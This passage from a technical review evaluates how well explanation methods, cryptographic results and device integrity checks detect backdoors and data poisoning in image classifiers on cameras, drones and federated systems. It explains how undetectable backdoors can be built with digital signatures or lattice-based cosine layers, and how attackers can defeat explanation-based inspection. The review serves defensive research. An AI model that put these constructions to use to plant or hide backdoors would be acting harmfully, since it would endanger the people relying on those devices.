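
All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it (last row). The dog-breed results were worse, with the clean network's gradient maps matching the ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright patch over a sticker is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless a further test, such as SentiNet's pasting step, shows that the sticker controls the label. The blurred background caused problems even when the researchers knew about it.

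The middle row represents a defender who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown shortcut, but these numbers clearly support that conclusion only for guided backpropagation, whose maps were very similar for both networks. The other three methods produced different maps, but it's unclear how much that would help the defender, since two clean networks trained separately might differ as much, and a camera's owner has no clean version of the suspect model for comparison.

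Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not reveal the tag. A camera's owner would have to think of testing for a yellow sticker before TCAV could help. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a decision. It also needed a test image that contained the shortcut.

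The clearest evidence comes from a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings for models that did rely on one.

| Explanation shown | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
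|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Some of the doubt was unrelated to the shortcut. Among people without a warning, those who saw influential training images also gave the clean model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. An automatic detector removes the need for a person to judge the explanations, but someone still has to decide which feature of a map it should treat as suspicious.

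### Replies and newer experiments

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published within months, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that rely on a shortcut with those from models that don't. This tests whether the explanations contain useful information, but a defender would need similar comparison models to use that information, as Sikka and colleagues' detector does.

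Recent methods have had some success by looking for patterns across many inputs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments, such as "sky" or "road", and records the average attribution of each one. Its summaries revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) does something similar for sound. It correctly described three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, but identified the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut.

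These are counterexamples to the 2022 conclusion, but they help less with backdoors. A shortcut occurs in ordinary data, so a large enough sample will include it, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that the owner's test images never contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this difficulty using a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their pictures. The network often labelled sheep without the patch as cows, and Grad-CAM couldn't explain the mistake because the patch wasn't in the image. Tracing the decision back to the training images revealed the patch, but someone who buys a finished camera rarely has those images.

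*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) also examines false alarms. Its image test adds a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of one class after training, so the model can't have learned to use it. An explanation method that attributes the model's output to that pixel because of its link with the class is therefore wrong. The paper proposes a correction that reduced this kind of error for every method and data type tested.

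### An attacker who expects an inspection

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that researchers have also built models whose explanations show no sign of tampering. A defender might combine several explanation methods, hoping the attacker has prepared for only one.

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) states that an attacker who can change a model's weights can mislead all the explanation methods it considers. A supplier who plants a backdoor in a camera's model can change the weights, so averaging those methods may not expose the backdoor. The average should be harder to distort by manipulating inputs, because changing an input to mislead one method often has a limited effect on the others.

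Combining methods is still useful against an attacker who hasn't planned for explanations, because different methods miss different triggers. Occlusion might highlight a black sticker that integrated gradients miss, and LIME found many of the large triggers that occlusion missed. If two methods each miss 20% of triggers and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If each also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising an alarm whenever either one does would increase the rate to almost 2%. If the attacker has prepared for both methods, both miss the same triggers, and the owner gets the extra false alarms with little or no improvement in detection.

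Disagreement between methods isn't a reliable warning either. In one example from *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion maps emphasised a narrow band of a medical scan, while Grad-CAM spread its attribution widely for the same prediction. The defender should also compute the maps independently because, according to the 2023 survey, requesting several explanations from a supplier's remote service can't in theory stop the service from hiding its true reasons.

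### Backdoors that no query can find

A better explanation method might overcome some of these failures. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain models and defenders, no polynomial-time method can detect the backdoor. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

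In one definition, a backdoor lets an attacker with a secret key slightly change any input so that the model gives the wrong answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

Their black-box theorem assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure, and nobody who can only query the model will detect it.

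The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The tampered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

This theorem applies directly to perturbation methods such as LIME and occlusion. Given the same altered copies of a clean image, these methods would produce the same explanation for the clean and tampered models. The explanations could differ only if one of the copies made the models disagree, and by the theorem, finding such an input is infeasible. SentiNet's pasting step would also fail, because a signature made for one image isn't valid for another.

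The theorem covers only black-box access, so it doesn't apply to methods that read weights, gradients or hidden units. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network, and someone inspecting the units might notice a group with no apparent function. But a gradient map of a clean image would probably still look normal, because a defender could estimate the same gradient by changing each pixel slightly and recording the score, and those queries can't reveal a difference. Without the key, the defender couldn't find a triggered input even with a complete copy of the weights.

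Retraining might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient-based training never changes it. This would be easy to notice on a drone that is supposed to learn in flight, because the network's weights would stay the same after every batch.

### Backdoors hidden from white-box inspection

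The white-box theorem gives the defender the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even in the worst case. The model is a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

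Honest training draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws each hidden unit's numbers from a distribution that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest one. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the argument of every cosine by about $\pi$. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, this reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer.

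The theorem applies to any efficient method that computes explanations and judges them by a rule, however many maps or unit scores it combines. A scan like NeuronInspect would therefore do no better than guessing on these models. However, the attacker's key is no longer safe once the trigger is in use. Anyone who obtained a triggered input and its original could subtract one from the other to recover the key, which works on every input.

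Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Their proof assumes that it is computationally hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

These proofs require the random layer to keep the values the attacker drew, but training usually adjusts every layer of an image classifier such as ResNet-18. It is not known whether such a backdoor can survive further training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in the roadside camera would be undetectable. But if its assumption is right, no efficient explanation method can be guaranteed to detect backdoors in every kind of model.

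A defender may be able to disrupt a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's outputs over several noisy copies of the input, which prevents very small changes from having a large effect. This takes only a fixed number of forward passes, so it could suit a small device. But the noise has to be much larger than the attacker's change. A yellow sticker on a road sign is a large change, and enough noise to mask it might also obscure the sign.

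### Whether the assumptions still hold

These proofs depend on hardness assumptions, and AI systems weakened some related assumptions in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish that P equals NP. A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions, but a faster algorithm that still takes more than polynomial time doesn't. The assumption behind the black-box theorem therefore stands, though it remains unproven.

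Some signature schemes are less secure than others. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards, which aim to resist quantum computers, are not affected. If an attacker used a scheme that a defender could break, the defender could forge a signature and expose the backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues' construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could choose a secure one.

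The cosine result depends on general lattices, which have no special structure. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but by 15 August other researchers had shown that it couldn't work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). In November, Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on some structured lattices. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with either conventional or quantum computers. Other results in the same work strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

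Sparse PCA is presumed hard in large part because of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of $k$ points, all connected to one another, in a random network of $n$ points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (September 2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for groups much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$.

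## Simulated attacks on drones, swarms and edge networks

When a drone crashes at sea or in hostile territory, investigators often can't recover its computer. If the drone was learning in flight, its latest weights are lost too, and the only remaining copy of the model dates from take-off. Scanning that copy can't reveal anything the drone learned afterwards. Huang and colleagues built FIRA for this situation, to send a small part of the changing model by radio to a ground station, which can then partly rebuild the model after a crash.

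In the main example, a military drone follows enemy tanks and keeps training on its own camera images. The enemy puts a mark on the tanks, and the drone gradually learns to follow the mark. When the enemy removes it, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to shoot down or capture. This reverses the usual backdoor, in which a model fails when the mark appears.

### Rebuilding a lost model

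FIRA works in five steps:

1. Before the flight, a computer on the ground calculates how much each filter in the model contributes to each output category, and ranks the filters.
2. The same computer analyses the drone's control software and draws a graph of which modules send messages to which others. It connects the model to this graph.
3. During the flight, the drone sends telemetry and the current weights of the top-ranked filters, as many as the radio link allows.
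4. After a crash, the ground station finds the moment when motor power became abnormal. It follows the time-stamped messages backwards through the graph to see whether a command from the model came first.
5. The ground station copies the last weights it received before the crash into the take-off model and scans the result for a backdoor.

The ranking uses conductance, the version of integrated gradients for units inside a network. For filter $k$ and category $c$, the score is

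$$s_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x \in X_c} \Bigl(\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Cond}_{k,i,j}(x)\Bigr)^2$$

where $X_c$ is a set of images from the category and $i,j$ are positions in the filter's grid of responses. Because of the square, a filter that strongly lowers the category's score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

The last step uses ABS, an existing scanner that artificially activates units and monitors the output. FIRA uses explanations to choose which weights to send, then relies on the scanner, which investigators can replace, to determine whether the model has been tampered with.

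### What fits through the radio link

The drones ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. By Huang and colleagues' count, one layer has 960 filters with 3 × 3 × 160 = 1,440 weights each. At 4 bytes per weight, a filter takes 5,760 bytes, and the whole layer takes

$$960 \times 5{,}760 = 5{,}529{,}600 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.53 \text{ MB}$$

or about 44 megabits. Long-range drone radios typically carry 0.25 to 5 Mb/s, and telemetry needs part of that. At 0.1 Mb/s, the lowest rate in the tests, one copy of the layer would take more than seven minutes. A drone that trains after every 32 frames, at 10 frames a second, would update its weights more than 130 times in those seven minutes.

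FIRA sends only about 70 filters at 0.1 Mb/s, 100 at 0.2 Mb/s and 150 at 0.3 Mb/s. Seventy filters take up 403,200 bytes (3.2 megabits), so sending them at 0.1 Mb/s should take 32 seconds, but Huang and colleagues report an average of 1.8 seconds. This may be because the standard MobileNetV2 uses 1 by 1 filters with 160 weights in layers of this width. Seventy of those would take 1.8 seconds to send at 2 bytes per weight, but the paper specifies 4 bytes.

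With a transfer time of 1.8 seconds, the ground station could receive fresh weights after every training round. With 32 seconds, its copy would be about ten rounds old, and investigators might miss an attack that began shortly before the crash.

The rebuilt model mixes a few updated filters with many old ones, so it contains only a weakened form of the backdoor. The table gives results for one version of the drone's control software. The rebuilt models cover the three tested bandwidths, from lowest to highest.

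| Mission | Filters sent | Attack success, all 960 filters | Attack success, rebuilt model | Clean accuracy before and after poisoning, all 960 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 70 to 140 | 61.1% | 15.9% to 21.6% | 98.4%, 92.6% |
| Landing | 140 to 320 | 82.0% | 13.6% to 24.0% | 98.8%, 83.9% |
| Navigation | 72 to 150 | 56.3% | 13.8% to 19.4% | 99.1%, 75.0% |
| Target following | 70 to 140 | 95.9% | 11.2% to 19.4% | 100%, 100% |

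The scanner could usually find even these weakened backdoors, but it might not always have been necessary. As the last column shows, poisoning also reduced accuracy on clean images in three of the four missions, by as much as 24 percentage points. An investigator with the complete model could have noticed that with an ordinary test. Most of the drop did not appear in the rebuilt models. In the navigation mission, the model with 72 updated filters still scored 94.6%.

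### The 48 crashes

Huang and colleagues simulated 48 crashes, one for each combination of four missions, four versions of the control software and three bandwidths. FIRA attributed 46 of them (95.8%) correctly. The same four models appear throughout and many of the results are identical, so the 48 crashes are not independent trials.

FIRA found every poisoned category in 35 of the 48 cases. It missed at least one in all 12 landing crashes and in one target-following crash. In the landing crashes, it found 55% of the poisoned categories. The scanner listed between two and seven categories in each of these cases, and a list of seven has a good chance of including the one that caused the crash even if the categories are chosen at random.

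One of the two failures was a landing crash at 0.3 Mb/s, the lowest bandwidth for that mission. The scanner flagged two poisoned categories but missed the one that caused the crash. It found that category at 0.6 Mb/s, with more filters.

The other failure is harder to explain. In one target-following case, the scanner found the backdoor at 0.1 and 0.3 Mb/s, but not at 0.2 Mb/s. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the filters ranked 70 to 140, which mostly behaved normally and may have masked the poisoned ones. But the successful test at 0.3 Mb/s included those filters too, and the scanner succeeded at 0.2 Mb/s with the other three versions of the software. The failure may be due to random variation in the scan or the training. Repeating the runs could have tested this.

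A more serious problem is that all 48 crashes involved a poisoned model. A program that always blamed the model would have got every case right, two more than FIRA did. No crash was caused by wind or a broken motor while the drone was running a clean model. The cases therefore didn't test whether FIRA can distinguish cyberattacks from environmental and mechanical problems, as the team's university, Georgia Tech, announced it had.

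Neither the main results nor the appendices report a scanner result for a clean model, so FIRA's false-alarm rate is unknown. The team could have measured it on the networks they rebuilt as they were before the poisoning. They report attack success rates of 0% to 3% for these networks, but no scanner results. The false positives they do report are in the graph of software modules. In three of the four software versions, FIRA identified five modules too many.

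A modest false-alarm rate could make the scanner's results unreliable. Suppose poisoning caused 10 of 1,000 crashes, and the scanner caught all ten poisoned models but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 109 models, of which 99, or about nine in ten, would be clean.

A correct finding that the model was poisoned doesn't prove that the backdoor caused the crash. The ground station doesn't receive the camera images, so investigators can't check whether a trigger was in view. A gust of wind could bring down a poisoned drone just after the model gave a sensible command, and FIRA might still attribute the crash to the model.

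A workstation with 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia A6000 GPU ran both the simulated world and the drone's software. Huang and colleagues found that processor use did not increase and memory use changed by no more than 0.5%. Those figures are weak evidence of how the much smaller computer on a real drone would perform, and the tests used no physical radio.

The threat model also excludes anyone who can run malicious code on the drone, alter its logs or jam its radio. An attacker who controls the software could run poisoned weights on the drone while transmitting clean ones. This exclusion also covers the Rowhammer attack by Li and colleagues.

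### Dividing the work between drone and ground

FIRA avoids most of the resource demands that make explanations difficult on small devices. The ground computer finishes all the attribution before take-off, and in flight the drone only copies and sends weights already in its memory. However, the ranking describes the model before the attack, so Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss filters that become important only as the drone learns.

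They also don't compare their ranking with a simpler way of choosing which filters to send, such as picking those whose weights have changed most. The drone could find these by subtraction, with no attribution. Without this comparison, it isn't clear how much the explanations contribute to FIRA's results.

A ground station could learn more if the drone also sent some images. A compressed 20 KB frame would take 1.6 seconds to send at 0.1 Mb/s. Explaining that frame with the rebuilt model might not work, because a trigger changes the rebuilt model's answer less than a quarter of the time. The drone could instead calculate a class activation map with its own current weights. MobileNetV2's structure allows this, and a 7-by-7 map takes only 49 bytes at one byte per cell. Investigators would then have the last image, the model's decision and a rough idea of which part of the image influenced that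 decision.

A roadside camera with a fast connection could send its entire model to a larger computer, which could then run any of the white-box scans on an exact copy. This would remove the need to choose between filters. ResNet-18 takes 11.2 MiB at 8 bits per weight, so sending it at 10 Mb/s would take about nine seconds.

### Poisoned swarms and litter detectors

Other simulations use explanations more directly, to check whether poisoning changes which inputs a model relies on. Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) present a framework called PADEX in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*. They simulated drones that form teams to observe a point of interest. A team with too many members wastes effort, and members that watch from similar angles add little.

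Asadi and colleagues solved 10,000 of these team-forming problems and trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the best team from the drones' positions. They then mixed false positions and poor teams into the training data, calculated SHAP values for 100 test cases, and compared them with those for the clean model.

When 40% of the data was poisoned, accuracy fell from 91% to 63%. The SHAP values differed clearly from those of the clean model at 30% and 40% poisoning, with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0007. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if poisoning had no effect.) At 20% the p-value was 0.26, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the effects of poisoning become identifiable above 10%, but this SHAP test supports that conclusion only at 30% and above.

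PADEX also needs a trusted clean model for comparison. The study doesn't compare two clean models trained on different samples, which would show how much SHAP values vary without an attack. Someone who has test cases with known answers could detect a fall from 91% to 63% without using explanations.

Ottun, Akintola and colleagues (2024), in *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments*, studied a model that a drone might use to recognise litter. Ottun (2025) describes the experiment in more detail in *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*. The model was trained on photographs of glass, paper, cardboard, metal, plastic and other rubbish. The experimenters poisoned part of the data by blurring images or hiding extra information in the image files (steganography).

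| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy with blurring | Accuracy with hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 52% |
| 20% | 53% | 52% |
| 30% | 53% | 62% |
| 40% | 60% | 67% |

Accuracy partly recovered at the highest levels of poisoning. Ottun suggests that a small amount of poison disrupts what the model learns, while a large amount starts to dominate it.

The team applied LIME, SHAP and occlusion to ten test images from each category. For each method, they measured how widely the importance of the poisoned pixels varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Ottun treats a higher value as a sign that the method identifies poisoned data better. For blurred images, the averages were 0.35 for LIME, 0.30 for occlusion and 0.17 for SHAP. For hidden information they were 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10. (The thesis states that the values were larger for hidden information,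 but these averages show the opposite for all three methods.)

The differences between methods were statistically significant, but the measurements don't show that any method works as a detector, because they don't include a threshold for raising an alarm or the share of clean images that would trigger a false alarm. The explanation tests ran on Google Colab, a cloud computing service, so they don't show how fast the methods would run on a drone. Ottun warns that the processing would drain a drone's resources and that the methods require some prior knowledge of the attack.

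The same thesis also proposes AntiVenom, a detector that uses no explanations. It records measurements such as processor use, memory and temperature while a device trains, and counts abrupt changes. In tests on ten Raspberry Pi 4 boards, classifiers that used only these changes identified poisoning with an average accuracy of 76%, or 80% with extra information about the model's performance. Each training step requires the same arithmetic for a clean image and a blurred one, so the signal may come partly from the length of training. Ottun found in a separate test that poisoning made training take longer. AntiVenom is light enough to run on a small device, but even with the extra information it is wrong one time in five, so its results only justify further investigation.

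Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues, in *From Opacity to Clarity*, compared an obvious attack with a subtle one. They trained a small neural network to classify network traffic from 22 features, with 279 training examples and 103 test examples. It was 96% accurate before any attack. When they randomly changed half of the labels, the SHAP values of the most important features shifted considerably. When they added artificial examples that closely resembled the real data, accuracy changed much less and the SHAP values stayed similar to those of the clean model.

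In all three studies, explanations changed most clearly when the attack damaged the model's ordinary performance. A backdoor like the one triggered by the marked stop sign barely affects ordinary performance, so these results give little reason to expect SHAP values for clean inputs to reveal it.

### Flipped labels in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a server, which combines them. The server never receives the data, so it can't check the labels. An attacker who controls one device can flip labels, for example by marking every 7 as a 1.

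A single poisoned device may reduce the combined model's accuracy only slightly. In Ottun's tests with ten devices, the combined litter model was 73.6% accurate without poisoning. Flipping 30% of the labels on one device reduced this to 70.1%. With four such devices, accuracy fell to 59.3%, and with all ten to 36.6%. The combined model's accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect the first attacker, and it doesn't identify which device is responsible.

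Explanations can help here because the server receives many versions of the same model. It can apply each device's update separately, run every version on the same image, and compare the explanation maps. In a model trained on 7s labelled as 1s, the map for "1" might highlight the top stroke of a 7, while the maps from untampered devices would not.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) had the server produce a heat map for each update and pass it through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct its input. The server treated an update as malicious if the autoencoder reconstructed its map badly. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) instead compares Grad-CAM heat maps one class at a time using DBSCAN, which groups similar items and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. The paper reports accurate detection on small images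 of handwritten digits and clothing, even when a substantial share of the devices were malicious.

The comparison can run on edge servers, which sit between the devices and the cloud, as in the thesis *Edge-Assisted Detection and Mitigation of Label-Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Systems*. The computation should be manageable. For 100 devices and ten classes, one image requires 1,000 maps, which would take 40 seconds at 40 ms each.

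Differences between honest devices are a bigger obstacle. A camera in a snowy town might learn from very different images than the others and produce unusual maps without any attack. Images of digits and clothing are an easy test of this problem, because examples of each class look much alike. If attackers control most of the devices, they could form the largest group, and the server would need another way to tell which group is honest.

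A server that compares explanations has to see each device's update, and updates can reveal something about the data behind them. To protect privacy, some systems use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update, so it can't compare explanations across devices. Ottun assumes this protection when testing AntiVenom, which doesn't need access to the individual models.

Flipped labels are also easier to detect than a backdoor because they change how a model treats ordinary images. The review *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a system that uses methods such as Grad-CAM to identify participants who try to plant a backdoor. However, explanation maps of clean images may not reveal a backdoor.

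### Tampered models on devices in service

In the drone, swarm, litter and traffic experiments, the researchers did the poisoning themselves. None of these studies examined a tampered model recovered from a device in service, so they can't show how common such attacks are or which triggers real attackers would choose.

Accident records may not show this either. A crash caused by a backdoor can look like an ordinary navigation error, and if the updated model is lost, investigators have nothing to scan. So a low number of known cases would be weak evidence that attacks are rare. A camera or phone is easier to examine because investigators can usually recover it. To document a case convincingly, they would need a copy of the weights running at the time, an approved version for comparison, and ideally an input that triggers the backdoor.

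## Integrity checks on the device and its model

When investigators have both the weights a camera was running and the version its manufacturer approved, they can compare the two directly. The owner can make the same comparison every day, before anything goes wrong. The comparison requires only a reliable record of what the manufacturer released, not a trigger or an explanation of how the model reaches its decisions.

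### Hashing the model file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that also gives it. If an attacker changes even one weight in a model file, its digest will be completely different from the original's.

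This avoids the main problem with explaining single frames. An unchanged file doesn't cause false alarms, however often the camera repeats the check.

Hashing is also quick. A 5 MB model would take 0.1 seconds at 50 MB/s. Real speeds depend mostly on whether the chip has a dedicated hashing circuit. *Crypto Benchmark on STM32F7 MCU*, from the cryptography software maker Oryx Embedded, gives speeds for a Cortex-M7 running at 216 MHz. Texas Instruments' *Cryptographic Performance and Energy Efficiency on SimpleLink™ CC13x2/CC26x2 Wireless MCUs* (2020) gives times for hashing 16,000 bytes on small wireless chips. These times are scaled up to 5 MB in the table.

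| Chip | Method | Speed | Time for 5 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M7 | Software | 5.8 MB/s | 0.86 s |
| Cortex-M7 | Hashing circuit | 145 MB/s | 0.035 s |
| Wireless chip | Software | 0.78 MB/s | 6.4 s |
| Wireless chip | Hashing circuit | 37 MB/s | 0.13 s |

These chips have at most about 1 MB of built-in flash, so a 5 MB model would need external memory, and reading it could take longer than hashing it. On the wireless chips, the hashing circuit also used about one fifty-fourth as much energy as software did to hash 16,000 bytes.

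Even 6.4 seconds is short compared with the three minutes a scan like NeuronInspect would take on the roadside camera. Checking the 11.2 MiB of weights in an 8-bit ResNet-18 would take the Cortex-M7 about 2 seconds in software or 0.08 seconds with the circuit.

### Signatures and measured boot

The camera also needs the correct digest to compare against. An attacker who can overwrite the model can probably overwrite a digest stored next to it. The manufacturer therefore signs the digest with a private key, and the camera checks the signature with the matching public key, which it keeps where ordinary software can't change it. On the Cortex-M7, Oryx Embedded measured 10 ms to check an Ed25519 signature, 27 ms for 2048-bit RSA and 36 ms for ECDSA on a common 256-bit curve. These times don't depend on the size of the model, because the signature covers only the digest.

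A valid signature doesn't show that the file is current. An attacker could reinstall an old model that the manufacturer signed before discovering a fault in it, unless the camera also rejects version numbers lower than the last one it ran. The signature scheme may also become insecure while the camera is still in use. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some internet cryptography are a reason to design devices so that the manufacturer can replace the scheme later.

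An attacker might instead replace the program that checks the signature with one that approves everything. Measured boot is a defence against this. It starts with a small piece of code that the attacker can't change, usually in read-only memory. That code hashes the next program, adds the digest to a protected record, and only then starts the program. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the last one hashes the model. If $r$ is the record and $m$ is the digest of the next component, the update is

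$$r_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA256}(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two strings end to end. The false checking program can't hide, because an earlier program hashed it before it started. It can add further entries to the record, but it can't remove its own, since that would mean running the hash function backwards.

Measured boot only keeps a record, but many devices also use secure boot, which stops a component from starting if it fails its check. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for language models on phones and similar devices, relies on hardware that checks the bootloader, the core of the operating system and the list of hardware components each time the device starts.

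### Remote attestation

A record inside the camera is no use to an owner with 500 cameras along a motorway, who needs each camera to report it. Remote attestation takes three steps:

1. The owner's server sends the camera a random number that it has never used before.
2. Protected hardware in the camera signs the random number and the boot record together, using a private key that the camera's other software can't read.
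3. The server checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the record with the value for the approved software and model.

Without the random number, an attacker could save a report from before the attack and send it again every day afterwards.

Even a genuine report describes only what the camera loaded. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) points out that such a report does not guarantee what the device computes next. Malware that arrived after the camera started could ignore the approved model and send out its own labels.

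Their system adds a proof of execution, a signed statement that a particular program ran from start to finish on the approved model and produced a particular output. Each request contains a higher number than the last, so nobody can pass off an old proof as new. The proof also covers the code that reads the camera, which stops malware from substituting another image before it reaches the network. It would not detect a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera photographs the sticker as part of the scene.

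Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a microcontroller with TrustZone-M, an Arm technology that divides a chip into a protected part and an ordinary part. The protected part had 64 KB of memory, too little for their 76 KB network. VECODI therefore runs the network in ordinary memory and blocks all other software from interrupting it or reading its private weights. This requires 1,523 lines of code in the protected part, compared with 34,865 if the whole network ran there. The chip blocked all of a handful of staged attacks, including a replayed request and an attempt to read the protected memory.

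This protection added 0.83 ms to an inference of 1,161 ms, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 ms, which is too long for a camera that has 80 ms to spare per frame. A faster signature could solve this, since the Cortex-M7 produced an Ed25519 signature in 11 ms in Oryx Embedded's benchmark. Proving only a sample of frames would be weaker, because the request arrives before the network runs, so malware could behave properly for those frames alone.

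Phones and larger boards have more resources for protected execution. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) describes running a model inside a "realm", a protected virtual machine on newer Arm processors, with hardware-backed attestation. The experiment used a simulated device, so it is weak evidence of speed on a real phone.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026), a good guide to current practice, recommends attestation for the device and provenance for the model, meaning evidence of where a file came from and how its maker built it. Each covers a gap in the other, since an approved device can load a poisoned model and a trusted model can run on a compromised device. Approval should expire unless the device renews it with fresh evidence, because the device's state can change after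 deployment. A drone out of radio contact can't renew its approval with a distant server, so it has to make the checks itself.

Microsoft also warns that protection has to extend to the accelerator. Otherwise, someone might use privileged software or an unprotected path to the chip to change the weights after decryption. A camera with an NPU could pass an attestation of its main processor and still have this weakness.

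Organisations without such hardware can at least keep a log. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises security staff to record the hashes of firmware and models along with attestation results. It advises small organisations to set alerts for any change in a hash.

### Checksums while the model runs

A Rowhammer attack changes only the copy of the model in main memory, so the file in storage and the boot record still have the right digest. Hashing the copy in memory would reveal the change, but this takes 2 seconds for ResNet-18 in software, which is too slow for the camera to do for every frame. Researchers have therefore designed faster checks that run alongside the network.

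Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divided the 8-bit weights of each layer into groups and added up each group. From the sum $M$, they kept two bits:

$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes the group's sum by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Suppose a group's sum is 300, so $S_A = 1$ and $S_B = 0$. If an attacker flips the top bit of one weight from 0 to 1, the sum falls to 172, $S_A$ becomes 0 and $S_B$ becomes 1. Flipping a bit worth 4 might raise the sum to 304, which leaves both bits unchanged. RADAR leaves this gap because the attack it was designed for almost always flips top bits.

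Two opposite flips in the same group would cancel out. To make this hard to arrange, RADAR groups weights that are far apart in the layer and uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before summing each group.

In the tests, each attack flipped 10 bits of ResNet-18, which reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the 10 on average, and detecting one is enough to raise an alarm. In simulation, the check added 1.8% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3% to that of the smaller ResNet-20. A standard error check called CRC added 9.7% for ResNet-18 and needed 36.4 KB of reference data, compared with 5.6 KB for RADAR. RADAR can also set every weight in a flagged group to zero, which restored accuracy to 60.7%. That might keep a camera working until it can reload the original weights.

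Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, checked fewer layers but checked them more thoroughly. Their method reads the weights of a layer one byte at a time and updates a running value:

$$h_i = T(h_{i-1} \oplus x_i)$$

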